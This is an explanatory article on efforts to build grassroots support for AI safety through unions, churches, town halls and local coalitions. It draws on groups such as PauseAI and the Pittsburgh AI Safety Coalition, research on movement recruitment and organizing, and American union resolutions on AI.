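# Grassroots organizing for AI safety in unions, churches, town halls and discussion groups

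## How AI safety advocacy came to look for a public

AI safety advocates are people and groups who try to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. They worry about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and about later systems that may outdo people at almost everything and that nobody could reliably correct or switch off. The worst outcome they fear is human extinction. For years these advocates spoke mainly to experts, officials and the companies that build AI. Since about 2023, and much more since 2025, some have argued that they must also organize ordinary people where they already meet, in unions, churches, town halls and discussion groups. Most attempts so far have been American or British, which limits how well their lessons apply elsewhere.

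### The inside strategy

The advocates' backgrounds partly explain whom they talked to. In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, Frazier (2024) traced many of them to effective altruism, a movement that took shape at Oxford in the 2010s around careful reasoning about charity and later turned to threats to humanity's long-term survival. Others were law professors or computer scientists, some of whom worked for AI companies. People with these backgrounds know how to write papers and get meetings, but few of the advocates came from activism.

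AI safety advocates at first pursued an inside strategy, seeking change through research, briefings and contact with officials and companies, without a mass membership. This was a reasonable choice because a handful of companies build frontier AI, a fairly small number of officials oversee them, and a technically skilled person could hope to work for either.

The strategy worked for a while. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article from late 2025, credits it with several results. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required AI developers to be more open with the government. Britain set up its AI Security Institute, which hired leading technical staff away from AI companies to test the companies' models. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 included requirements for transparency and red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults) that advocates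 inside regulatory bodies had pushed for. Safety researchers within the companies got computing power to work on making AI systems do what people intend.

Much of this proved easy to undo. The Trump administration rescinded Biden's order, and in 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Critics worried that the gains inside the companies could amount to "safetywashing", in which safety staff improve their employer's reputation while it keeps building more powerful models at full speed. As Frazier notes, an open letter calling for a moratorium on AI development drew headlines but did not slow development.

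### The veto of SB 1047

Advocates' usual example is now SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. It was deliberately moderate and covered only very large or very costly models. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care against serious harm, publish and follow a safety and security protocol, undergo a yearly outside audit, protect whistleblowers, and be able to shut a model down in an emergency. Several of the largest AI companies fought the bill hard. The state legislature passed it anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

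Some advocates concluded that moderation had gained them nothing. They reasoned that if the companies would fight even a moderate proposal, they would fight any rule strong enough to matter, however cleverly it was drafted.

A single veto is limited evidence for that conclusion, since both houses had passed the bill and the inside strategy needed only the governor's signature to succeed. A year later the same governor signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The episode does show fairly well that when the governor weighed the industry's objections, there was no comparable pressure in favor of the bill. Industry pressure grew after the veto. In August 2025 a network of political fundraising committees called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million from technology investors and executives to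 back candidates friendly to AI and oppose the rest, according to Transformer.

### The groups

The turn toward the public had begun more than a year before the veto. Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, and the group held its first protest that month outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, the group wants to halt frontier AI development until developers can prove it safe and the public has democratic control of it. By May 2024 it was coordinating protests in thirteen countries. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes one British volunteer, Laiba Rehman, who has put her studies at the University of Leicester on hold. She hands out leaflets and gives public talks, and she helped arrange an emergency protest after a researcher at the AI company Anthropic resigned with a warning about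 extinction. PauseAI's central office warned in mid-2026 that its money would last only until October. The British chapter, at least, was still active in late November, when hundreds of people marched with it through London, according to Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*.

PauseAI US grew out of the same network but is a separate organization with its own leadership. It also asks for a pause, and was still operating in mid-2026. Its organizing director, Felix De Simone, came from environmental policy, and he told Transformer what he had learned there: "we shouldn't trust industry, nor should we allow it to set the narrative."

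ControlAI, which dates from 2023, campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It uses both strategies, briefing politicians and asking members of the public to act. Its website campaign, *Superintelligent AI*, was live in August 2026.

Stop AI, a more confrontational group from the San Francisco area, began in 2024. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that the authorities attributed to an activist, reportedly a senior member of Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. It is unclear whether Stop AI still functions as an organization. In 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old San Francisco woman, was sentenced to 14 days in jail over an AI protest, according to Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026).

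The newest of the main groups is Humans in Control. Vael Gates founded it in January 2026 to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 American presidential election, and in August handed it over to Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists it as a partner in a protest on October 20 that year. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labor unions launched Irreplaceable in August 2026, so its founders brought organizing experience that the older AI safety groups mostly lacked.

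### The proposal to go where people meet

In 2026 an advocate writing on a forum for effective altruists concluded that at least one wing of the AI safety movement has to leave its own circles and talk with people in person, in unions and churches, at town halls and in discussion groups.

The author argues that because the companies would not let even a mild bill like SB 1047 through, advocates should stop trimming their policies to fit current politics and try to change the politics. They should widen the range of measures a politician can discuss without looking extreme until it includes a pause in AI development. Even if a pause is not the policy that finally passes, making it thinkable will make strict regulation or a treaty between the United States and China look less outlandish. The author also holds that the public has a right to make the large decisions about AI.

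The next claim is that public outreach has been neglected. AI safety has produced a great many papers but very little for general readers, and almost none of its large organizations had tried activism or coalition-building. Only a little over 1,000 people had pledged to join a planned march on Washington, fewer than the number who work on AI safety. Yet there seemed to be public concern to build on. In polls from 2023 and 2024, 77 percent of Americans had little or no trust in business and government to use AI responsibly.

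No mass movement had formed by itself, according to the proposal, because ChatGPT was less than four years old and the danger still felt like science fiction. Researchers at Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, had reached a similar view a year earlier. They argued that movements need a shared grievance, a triggering event, leaders with a story to tell, money, and a political system open to change, and that AI was short of all of these. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025) sets out their argument and notes that people were "more infatuated with AI than fearful of it."

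The proposal also advises advocates to speak to people as equals and to start from what both sides object to, such as the concentration of wealth and power in a few companies. When neighbors of a planned data center complain about its water use, an advocate who corrects their figures may be right and still alienate them, because they hear one more expert telling them they are stupid. Most AI safety people aren't used to speaking as equals in this way, so the author wants to pair them with experienced organizers from other causes. The proposal's working example is a young coalition in Pittsburgh whose members include student groups and two unions.

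Some of this is already out of date. Union and religious bodies have begun to sign statements alongside AI safety groups. The signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders, along with ControlAI and PauseAI. But the decision to sign was made by each organization's leaders, and the proposal is meant to reach ordinary members, such as a teacher in the union who may never have heard of the declaration.

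### Mobilizing and organizing

Advocates could reach the public by mobilizing or by organizing. Mobilizing means getting people who already agree to take an action, such as signing a petition or marching. Organizing means bringing in new people and training them to lead others, so that the group can act repeatedly.

A nurse who has begun to worry about AI might come across Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a campaign fronted by popular video creators, and sign its statement in favor of a global slowdown through international agreements. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, promises to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The campaign has mobilized her in a minute. A volunteer who wanted to organize would instead ask her to invite eight colleagues to a talk in the break room, help her prepare it, and afterwards ask which two of the eight could give the talk on another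 ward. Organizing is far slower, and for the first month it produces almost nothing that a legislator would notice. After a year, though, the hospital may have a group that can write letters in March, fill a public meeting in June and question a candidate in October, without outsiders having to find those people again.

Humans in Control follows the second pattern, which it calls a snowflake model. Its employees look for volunteers who could lead and coach them, and each of those volunteers then builds a team. The model succeeds if those teams keep going once the staff step back, and the group says it is too early to tell whether they will.

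Most of what the public has seen is mobilizing. The October 20 walkout took place across 50 American cities and campuses, and KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) counted about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, the industry's home city. Turnout at one site on a Tuesday is a poor measure of a national campaign, but a call to action can only bring out people who are already persuaded, and there were few of them there. The forum proposal mixes mobilizing with organizing. It criticizes sympathizers for not signing up to a march, which is a complaint about mobilizing, and then recommends churches and union halls, which only make sense as places to organize.

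### Why a convinced legislator may not act

PauseAI has the most developed account of how public support would help. It starts with an imagined meeting in which a policy expert briefs a member of the European Parliament on catastrophic risk. The briefing is excellent and she more or less believes it, but she does nothing. To act, she would have to use political capital, fight an industry that her own government is courting for investment, and get ahead of colleagues who would rather wait and see who ends up looking foolish. Her constituents write to her about other things, and she tells herself that she would be hearing about this from them if it were really important.

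If she had received a steady stream of messages for six months before the meeting, from voters who care about AI and seem likely to remember it at the next election, she could act on the same briefing from the expert and defend herself to her colleagues. She would then have what PauseAI calls a constituency, meaning voters who care about an issue, are organized, and are visible to politicians.

Public pressure works partly by easing legislators' fear of being wrong alone. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, who once worked in finance, compares the legislator to a fund manager. Clients forgive a manager for losing money when the whole market falls, but they leave if he loses it on a bet few others made, even a sensible one. A politician who warns about AI before her colleagues do takes a similar risk, and a visible crowd of worried voters makes her less isolated.

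On this account, letters from the public show how many people care and how much trouble they will take. The letters do not have to make the argument, because the expert does that, so critics need not worry that thousands of clumsy ones would embarrass the cause. PauseAI takes this idea from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that movements impress the powerful by displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. It therefore leaves researchers and policy groups to design a treaty and do most of the work of persuading elites. It sees its own job as building public demand in several countries at once and having trained people ready when a shocking event briefly makes large changes possible.

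PauseAI offers one real case as evidence that AI safeguards need public support. At a conference it held at the European Parliament in February 2026, the Belgian member Saskia Bricmont agreed with its position and asked for more public support. Her response fits the theory, but she could also have been politely avoiding a commitment. The historical evidence is mixed. PauseAI concedes that countries agreed to restrict human cloning without a mass constituency, but replies that the money and national rivalry driving AI are far stronger. Biden's order and the EU's AI Act also came about without a mass constituency, but both gave way when political conditions changed. A constituency may therefore matter more for keeping a safeguard than for getting it.

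In the United States, money can also influence legislators' decisions. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that by October 2026, Leading the Future had reported a quarter with no new donations, and committees that support AI safety had become "a major funding force" in the midterm elections. Insiders with donors have therefore found a way to put pressure on legislators that does not depend on grassroots organizing. But those committees were spending their money on an electorate that already wanted AI regulated.

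That electorate lacks urgency. Wiblin (2026) writes in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but the issue "isn't yet extremely important to them." Political scientists use the term salience for how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, as distinct from what they think about it. If Wiblin is right, advocates have largely won the argument over opinion but have hardly begun to raise the issue's salience, which is what would frighten a politician. PauseAI's imagined legislator needs voters who will still care at the next election, and a minute spent on an online form is weak evidence that anyone will.

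## How people are recruited through groups they already belong to

Group recruitment means bringing people in through an organization they already belong to, rather than one by one. An organizer who wants voters to care about AI at the next election can start with organizations that will still be meeting then. Sociologists have studied group recruitment for about half a century, mostly in religious and civil rights movements, so applying their findings to AI takes some guesswork.

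### What an existing group provides

Suppose a volunteer wants to talk about AI with the bus drivers of a mid-sized city. If she hands out leaflets outside the depot, she gets perhaps ten seconds with each driver, who has no reason to trust her and doesn't expect to see her again. She does better if a driver she knows brings her to the monthly meeting of their union branch. The other drivers know him and have some idea whether he is sensible. The branch already has a room, and its secretary can give her ten minutes on the agenda. Drivers who respect the secretary will take that as a sign that the subject is worth their time.

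The branch will also meet again next month, so a driver who was half interested can hear more without special effort, and someone can ask him whether he wrote the letter he said he would. A new AI group has to persuade people to come to a second meeting, which is often harder than getting them to the first.

Recruiting through existing groups also has drawbacks. Branch members who came to talk about shifts may resent a talk about human extinction, and the secretary who let the volunteer in can decline to have her back. This approach also misses people who don't belong to any group, and only about one in ten American workers is in a union.

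PauseAI gives its volunteers similar advice in a guide to local organizing. It tells them their best recruits will often be friends, classmates and coworkers, and that every approach should end in a specific request, such as an invitation to a meeting at the library at seven the next evening. It also suggests contacting climate groups, labor organizations and effective altruism chapters. The volunteer writes to a group's leaders, explains what the two causes have in common, and asks them to pass a message to their members. After a few emails, she tries to get an invitation to speak. Her talk starts with her own reasons for getting involved and ends by inviting people to the next PauseAI meeting.

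Most of this recruitment draws individuals out of a group and into a PauseAI chapter. The chapter benefits from a trusted introduction, but it can't rely on meetings people already attend. A driver who regularly goes to union branch meetings must find another evening for AI. The branch could instead run its own AI campaign through its members and regular meetings, but it would then decide what to ask politicians for, and it might not ask for a pause.

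### Who joins, and who turns up

The early evidence came from asking members of movements how they had joined. Snow, Zurcher and Ekland-Olson (1980), in *Social Networks and Social Movements*, combined published figures on religious and political groups with their own data, including a study of Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement then growing in the United States. In most of the groups, roughly 60 to 90 percent of members had joined through someone they already knew.

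The main exception was the Hare Krishna movement, which found most of its members among strangers in public places. Snow and colleagues explained that devotees gave up most of their ties to outsiders when they joined, so they had few friends left to invite. AI safety advocates often have a milder form of this problem because the people they know are mostly other advocates.

These percentages mostly describe people who joined. If 80 percent of a group's members came in through a friend, friends may be unusually persuasive, or they may do most of the asking. The figure also leaves out everyone who had a friend in the movement and said no. AI safety advocates can use it to get a reasonable idea of where recruits will come from, but not to predict how many a given effort will produce.

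*Recruitment to High-Risk Activism*, by the sociologist Doug McAdam (1986), has a better comparison group. It studies Freedom Summer, a 1964 project in which civil rights organizations brought volunteers, most of them white students from the North, to Mississippi to register Black voters and teach in temporary schools. The work was dangerous, and in June Klansmen murdered three civil rights workers there. The organizers had kept the application forms, so McAdam could compare 720 people who went with 241 who applied but did not go.

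All 961 people had signed up for Freedom Summer, but some did not go. Those who went belonged to more organizations, had done more civil rights work before, and had more and stronger ties to other participants. The two groups differed much less in strength of belief. According to a passage quoted in the blog post *Activism and social linkages*, those who went "were not appreciably more committed to Freedom Summer than the no-shows," but their ties left them better placed to act on their commitment.

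This may be because a student who has told nobody about Mississippi can change his mind in private, while one whose roommate is also going would have to explain himself and would know someone on the bus. But McAdam could not assign friendships at random. People already deep in the movement would know more of the other volunteers, so some of the apparent effect of friendship may be due to dedication that the forms did not capture. Ties can also discourage people from going, as when a student's parents beg him to stay home.

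Everyone in McAdam's study had already applied, so it is about follow-through and offers little help in interesting a churchgoer who has never thought about AI. It is more relevant to the thousand or so people who had pledged to join a march on Washington about AI. If his result carries over, those who pledged along with a friend were more likely to turn up, and an organizer with a list of names should spend the week before the march introducing people who live near each other.

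That finding may not carry over fully, because going to an evening talk or writing to a legislator is far less risky than going to Mississippi in 1964. Gundelach and Toubøl surveyed 1,856 people, found through Facebook, about their part in the Danish movement to help refugees. People who did low-risk things also tended to do high-risk ones, but different factors influenced the two. For low-risk activity, the most important factors included people's emotional reactions and whether their lives left them free to take part. A frightening news story may therefore be enough to fill a room for one evening. Friends and organizational ties probably matter more when an AI group asks for a larger commitment, such as two evenings a month for a year. However, a sample drawn from Facebook probably overrepresents people who are already engaged, and few of the people an organizer meets in a union hall will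 be that engaged.

### Why one contact is often too few

Knowing one person in a movement may not be enough to make someone join. Damon Centola, who studies how behavior spreads through networks, and his coauthor Michael Macy argued in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007) that one acquaintance is enough to pass on news of a job opening, but a person deciding whether to do something costly, risky or odd usually wants to see several others do it first. Seeing several people do it shows that it is not just one friend's enthusiasm and makes it less embarrassing. Centola and Macy called this complex contagion. They showed mathematically that the loose, long-distance ties that spread news well can be bad at spreading such behavior, because they rarely connect a person to two people who are already doing it.

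Centola tested part of the idea in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (2010). He assigned 1,528 people in an online health community to networks of anonymous "health buddies," who got a message when one of their buddies joined a new health forum. Some networks were clustered, so that a person's buddies tended to be each other's buddies too, while others linked people at random to the same number of buddies. Joining spread faster in the clustered networks and reached about 54 percent of people, compared with 38 percent in the random ones. People who received a second message were more likely to join than those who received only one.

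Because this experiment assigned people at random, it is much stronger evidence of cause than the movement studies. But joining the forum took very little commitment, and the buddies were strangers. The experiment supports the claim that repetition from several people matters, but it did not test whether those people have to be trusted, or whether the effect grows with the size of the commitment. Both seem likely for AI activism, but they are extrapolations.

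An organizer has to choose between spreading supporters across many groups and concentrating them in a few. Twelve people who are convinced that AI is dangerous could, for example, be spread across twelve congregations of 100 members each, in which every member knows twenty others well. No member would then have two convinced friends in their own congregation. If all twelve instead belonged to one congregation and friendships formed at random, about three quarters of its other members would have at least two. Real friendships are not random, and the twelve would probably know each other best, so the true share would be lower. The other eleven congregations would also hear nothing. But a volunteer who gives one talk in each of twelve places and gains one enthusiast in each may achieve very little that lasts.

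### Groups that develop leaders

Recruits then need something to do. In *How Organizations Develop Activists*, the political scientist Hahrie Han (2014) asked why some local chapters of an association get many people involved and others do not. She studied two national associations, one working on the environment and the other on health, and used observation, surveys and field experiments to compare chapters with strong records of involving people with chapters that had weaker records.

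Some of the weaker chapters relied on what Han calls lone wolves, capable people who master the policy details and do most of the work themselves. Others mobilized, sending out many requests for small actions and taking whoever answered. The most active chapters mobilized too, but they also organized members by giving them real responsibilities, having them work together, and coaching them as they learned. Han argues that organizing changes people, so that a member who has run a meeting and discussed it afterwards with someone more experienced is more able, and often more willing, to run another.

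Her comparison is about as close as research has come to the choice that AI safety groups face, but it does not settle that choice. A gifted leader might both organize a chapter well and attract energetic members, and the two effects are hard to separate. The chapters she studied also had support from a national office and causes that most Americans had heard of since childhood. A new AI group started by a few strangers has neither, and it may need some mobilizing just to find more members. Her findings fit better where a union or church already has experienced leaders who could take up AI.

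### How training adds up

Organizing can outgrow mobilizing if the people it trains go on to train others. A simple model shows how, although it is only an illustration and its rates are invented. An organizer here means someone who recruits and leads others, as opposed to someone who attends. Each quarter, some organizers quit and the rest train new ones:

next quarter's organizers = this quarter's organizers × (share retained + new organizers trained per organizer)

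If a group keeps 80 percent of its organizers each quarter and every five organizers train two new ones, the total grows by a factor of 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 per quarter. After eight quarters, 100 organizers become 100 × 1.2⁸, or about 430. If the group keeps only 60 percent, the factor is 1 and the number stays at 100.

| Share retained each quarter | New organizers trained per organizer | Organizers after two years | Original 100 still active |
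|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 430 | 17 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 214 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 100 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 43 | 2 |

In the third row, the group starts and ends with 100 organizers, but only about two of the original 100 are left, and the group has had to train 320 people to stay the same size. Keeping an organizer who was about to quit adds as much to the total as training a new one, and it often takes less effort. PauseAI's advice to hold potlucks and go for drinks after meetings makes sense as a way to keep organizers, even though legislators won't notice these events. The same passage from the Freedom Summer research also supports this advice. The volunteers who were still active years later had stronger ties to organizations and had kept in touch with other activists.

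A campaign whose central office does all the recruiting might also start with 100 organizers, keep 80 percent of them each quarter and add 40. In the first quarter it would grow as much as the group in the top row. But the office would still add only 40 in each later quarter, while the number of organizers leaving would rise as the campaign grew. After two years it would have about 183 organizers, and it could never have more than 200, because at that size 40 would leave each quarter, as many as the office recruits.

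The model's weak point is its assumption that both rates stay constant. People usually recruit their most sympathetic friends first, so the number trained per organizer is likely to fall as a group works through a congregation or a workplace. A serious AI accident might raise that number for a few months. Few groups could sustain growth by a factor of 1.2 per quarter for long. At that rate, 100 organizers would become more than 3,800 in five years, which is a reason to distrust long projections. A group can easily measure both rates by comparing a list of who led something last quarter with a list of who led something this quarter.

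### The Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition

In February 2026 Max Blair, an oboist in the Pittsburgh Symphony, started the Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition, the working example in the forum proposal. In an April commentary for PublicSource, a local nonprofit newsroom, he described it as a nonpartisan, grassroots organization seeking federal legislation and an international treaty on frontier AI. Blair cited an Ipsos poll in which 66 percent of Americans thought AI development needed to slow down, and wrote that the hard part was turning that agreement into a force strong enough to matter. Pittsburgh seemed a good place to start because an industry coalition was promoting it as a city of "Steel and AI," which gave worried residents something local to object to.

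Blair set out to recruit organizations, and the League of Women Voters of Greater Pittsburgh and the local musicians' union joined early. According to the forum proposal, written by a friend of Blair's, the members also included Carnegie Mellon University's effective altruism chapter and the Pitt Democrats, and each of the two unions had about 1,000 members. The proposal also credited Blair with experience in other causes and with personal and professional connections well outside AI safety. Blair is a musician, so the musicians' union joining early is roughly what Snow and colleagues would have predicted, though a single case cannot test their prediction. Recruiting through existing ties also tends to bring in people from the recruiter's own circles. The coalition calls itself nonpartisan, but the only party group among these members is the Pitt Democrats.

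Recruitment slowed after the early successes. In *you should start a local org to lobby your representatives*, an account of the coalition's first months, Blair writes that he is not sure why. He had wrongly assumed that he would need at least fifteen member organizations before a congressional office took him seriously. Advocates outside Pittsburgh encouraged him to start lobbying anyway, and a handful of member organizations gave him enough credibility to get a meeting with the staff of one of the area's U.S. representatives.

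The first staff member Blair met was already worried about extinction and had been urging the congressman to take it more seriously. The congressman had repeatedly answered that he needed to see his constituents treat the issue as a top priority. Blair suggested working toward a treaty and a nonbinding resolution in favor of one. After an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, he sent news coverage and analysis to the office. That led to a longer meeting with the assistant who handles AI, and the assistant has since welcomed his updates. Blair has also been approaching other offices. So far the work has produced no law and no public statement from the congressman.

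Blair spends two to six hours a week on the coalition, and he thinks a newcomer who avoided his mistakes could get from founding a group to a first meeting in about a month. That is a good result for the time spent if the aim is access. Getting a meeting is weaker evidence that the coalition has built public support, since congressional staff often meet constituents who ask, and this office already had a sympathetic listener. The lobbying also appears to depend heavily on one person's spare time, much like the lone-wolf pattern that Han found in weaker chapters.

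Together the two unions have about 2,000 members, but a union can usually join a coalition by a decision of its officers, and many members may never hear of it. If both unions put a notice in their newsletters and 30 percent of members read it, 600 people know that the coalition exists. If one reader in twenty comes to a meeting, that makes 30 people, and if a third of those take on a task and finish it, the coalition has ten active members, or half of one percent of the unions' membership. These rates are invented too, and the real ones could be several times higher or close to zero.

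An affiliated union is still worth having. Its name on the coalition's website helped Blair look credible, and its officers can give him an introduction, a place in the newsletter and perhaps a slot at a meeting. He would then have to find the ten people and help them recruit others. If they grew at the rate in the top row of the table, there would be 43 of them after two years, far fewer than 2,000 but enough to keep letters coming steadily. The congressman asked for evidence of his constituents' priorities. Letters from thirty musicians over several months would give him some, whereas a union's name on a list shows what its officers were willing to support.

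## Organizing in unions

Winning over a union's members takes much longer than getting its officers to sign something, because a union has its own elections, rules about who may propose what, and members with more urgent problems at work. American union leaders have talked a great deal about AI since 2025, mostly about jobs, surveillance and human review of automated decisions. They have said far less about frontier AI, though in December 2026 the president of one large union called for a pause.

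### How an idea moves through a union

Suppose a high school teacher is worried about frontier AI. She might start by talking to a colleague the others respect, such as the one who helps teachers with complaints against the principal. If she persuades him, they can draft a resolution and bring it to their local, the union's branch for their school district. The local can take the resolution to a regional labor council, where teachers meet with bus drivers and electricians from other unions. It can also send it to the national union's convention, where elected delegates set policy. Many American unions also belong to the AFL-CIO, a federation of 65 unions with more than 15 million members, which holds its own convention.

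Elected officers and a committee of delegates screen resolutions at the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), under the convention rules in its *2026 Committee Reports Volume One* (2026). Locals, state federations and the executive council can submit resolutions, normally at least six weeks before the convention. Two elected officers must sign each one and certify that the local's members or its executive board approved it, so a resolution can reach the national convention without any vote by ordinary members. The committee then recommends for or against it, and may set it aside in favor of a similar one.

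In July 2026 the committee considered three AI resolutions. The strongest, number 50, criticized the union for growing too close to AI companies and would have committed it to seeking a block on AI use until strict regulations were in place. The committee chose number 49, a longer and milder text, over the other two. Delegates adopted it on July 18 as *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. The final version did not include the demand for a block, but it gained a clause defending workers who refuse to use unsafe or untested AI, with wording very close to that of number 51.

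A teacher's resolution may therefore end up as only a sentence in someone else's. Union leaders also write much of the text. Education Week's *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities* (2026) reports that the delegates codified an AI plan the union had already announced in May. The AFT counted more than 3,000 delegates for its 1.875 million members, or about one for every 600, so most members had no direct part in the debate.

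Ideas also moved both up and down the labor movement in Washington State. In March 2026 MLK Labor (2026), the labor council for the Seattle area, resolved to try to avoid AI software in its own work and to attend the state labor council's AI summit the following month. The Washington State Labor Council's *Resolution in Favor of Artificial Intelligence Tools That Supplement Workers* (2026), dated July 23, asks the AFL-CIO to consider pressing for federal trade-adjustment money to cover people who lose their jobs to AI. The resolution ends with eight goals that match the principles in the AFL-CIO's AI agenda almost word for word.

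After a resolution passes, a union can pursue it by bargaining with employers or lobbying the government. Through bargaining, the Culinary Union in Las Vegas has won retraining, severance pay, six months' notice of new technology, and the right to negotiate again when an employer adds AI to an existing system, according to NOTUS's *Labor Unions Can’t Keep Up With AI*. Partnership on AI's *These 3 Agreements Secured AI Protections for 30000 Union Workers* describes deals involving unions in Ireland, Italy and Pennsylvania.

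But a hotel can't promise that OpenAI will stop training larger models. Workers at the AI companies could bargain over that, but as the MLK Labor resolution notes, none of the big technology companies is widely unionized. A union that wants limits on frontier AI has to lobby for them with its endorsements, money and members' votes, and those members have to care enough about the issue for politicians to notice.

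### Finding the workers whom others follow

Jane McAlevey, an American union organizer and scholar who died in 2024, argued in *No Shortcuts* (2016) that organizers spend too much time with enthusiasts. The first worker to volunteer is often someone the others don't listen to. McAlevey looked instead for people coworkers already turned to for help, even if they had no interest in the union or disliked it. She called them organic leaders.

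An organizer finds leaders by asking workers whom they go to when the schedule is wrong or when they don't know how to handle a difficult parent. When the same name keeps coming up, the organizer talks with that person, listens to what she wants changed, and eventually asks her to get her coworkers to sign something. She is probably a leader if most of them sign within a few days; otherwise she is the wrong person, even if she is keen.

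McAlevey called the next part structure tests, a series of public actions that get steadily harder, such as signing a petition that will hang in the staff room, wearing a sticker on the same day as everyone else, attending a rally, and finally striking. The actions are public because people risk nothing by saying yes in private. The organizer records who took part in each workplace to find the ones where support is weak, even if the total is high.

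A hypothetical teachers' local with 240 members, 60 in each of four schools, wants its representative in Congress to support a pause on frontier AI. It first asks members to sign a petition, then to wear a sticker, then to attend an evening meeting with the representative's staff.

| School | Signed the petition | Wore the sticker | Came to the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 48 | 40 | 14 |
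| East | 45 | 36 | 12 |
| South | 39 | 9 | 1 |
| West | 12 | 11 | 6 |
| All 240 members | 144 (60%) | 96 (40%) | 33 (14%) |

The petition did well overall, but it overstates support at South, where at least 30 of the 39 signers would not display the sticker in front of their colleagues. Many of them signed out of politeness. West has a small committed group that has failed to persuade the other 48 teachers, who probably listen to someone else. The organizer should find out who that is and talk with her, even if she thinks the concern about AI is nonsense. If she changed her mind and brought 30 colleagues with her, the petition would have 43 signatures at West and 175 overall, or 73 percent of the local.

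McAlevey's evidence came mostly from case studies of campaigns that went well, so it doesn't show how often the method fails. She also developed the method for fights with an employer, in which workers can strike. Teachers who want a pause on frontier AI have nothing comparable to withhold from the companies that build it. The counting would still be useful to them, because it shows how many members will turn up and which schools need more work. But a member has to do this work, and an AI safety volunteer from outside can at most help her prepare.

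### What unions have asked for

In October 2025 the AFL-CIO launched its Workers First Initiative on AI. Its eight principles call for stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, copyright protection, worker training, a say for workers in AI research, transparency, careful government purchasing, and protection of civil rights. None of them would limit how powerful AI systems become.

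The AFL-CIO mostly uses "AI safety" to mean protections against surveillance, unfair dismissal and similar harms. An AI safety advocate could easily read its launch announcement as agreement that AI could cause human extinction, because it calls for strong AI safety policy and quotes Lorena Gonzalez, who leads California's labor federation, calling unregulated AI "an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity." An advocate and a union member can therefore agree at a meeting that AI safety is urgent while having different laws in mind.

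California unions backed a bill to stop AI systems from firing workers without human oversight. The AFL-CIO's *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI* complains that Governor Newsom vetoed it after it passed both houses. This complicates the argument that SB 1047, the AI safety bill he vetoed in 2024, failed because it had no public behind it, since the unions had a large organized membership and still lost. Such a constituency may still improve a bill's chances.

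Union polling on AI in 2026 covered only workplace issues. The National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground* reports a speech in which AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler cited the federation's survey of more than 1,200 workers. Ninety-five percent said employers should not use AI for hiring, firing or setting pay, and 94 percent wanted to know if AI was monitoring them. *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead* reports the federation's polling of voters, in which 79 percent opposed using AI without meaningful human oversight and 72 percent wanted workers to have a voice in how employers introduce it. These are an advocate's own polls, and agreement that high usually means that the question was easy. They show little about what people would give up for these protections, and an AI safety group can't use them to judge whether union members would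 support a pause.

In April several union presidents joined Senator Bernie Sanders at a press conference against "AI oligarchs." Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* quotes Shuler calling the race to advance AI at all costs "reckless and dangerous." Shawn Fain of the autoworkers' union wanted workers to get a fair share of the profits, and he has pushed for a 32-hour week. The union leaders were mainly concerned about who would gain from AI and who would lose their jobs.

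Delegates to the AFL-CIO convention in Minneapolis in June took the same position. They easily passed *We Want Good Jobs Today and Tomorrow* (2026), a long resolution on the economy whose section on AI repeats the eight principles. It promises a campaign for protective laws in every state, a stronger safety net and a say for workers at every stage of innovation. It also demands that working people decide "how and whether" companies develop and deploy AI. The section doesn't call for a pause, though a delegate could cite those words in support of one.

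The leaders' remarks to NOTUS help explain why. The United Food and Commercial Workers had 12,800 members at 110 Kroger supermarkets around Dallas in 2018 and has 8,900 now, working 3 million fewer hours. Bryan Wynn, the union's bargaining director, said Kroger uses AI to track shoppers and cuts staff hours to match. Other causes may account for part of the loss, but Wynn still has members who need those hours this month and a contract to negotiate with the company that cut them. Gwen Mills, who leads the hospitality workers' union, said that everyone trying to put guardrails on AI was behind. It would be hard to ask leaders in that position to spend time on a danger that most of their members have never raised.

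### Data center jobs

Some union members stand to gain from more AI in the short term, because AI companies need enormous data centers and union electricians, plumbers and carpenters build many of them. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that private nonresidential construction spending outside data centers was nearly 8 percent lower in June 2026 than a year earlier, while spending on data centers reached a record $6.5 billion in July and accounted for all the growth in nonresidential construction that month. In Northern Virginia, the work has allowed one electricians' local to take on hundreds of new apprentices. Construction workers often go months between jobs, so steady work like this matters a great deal to them.

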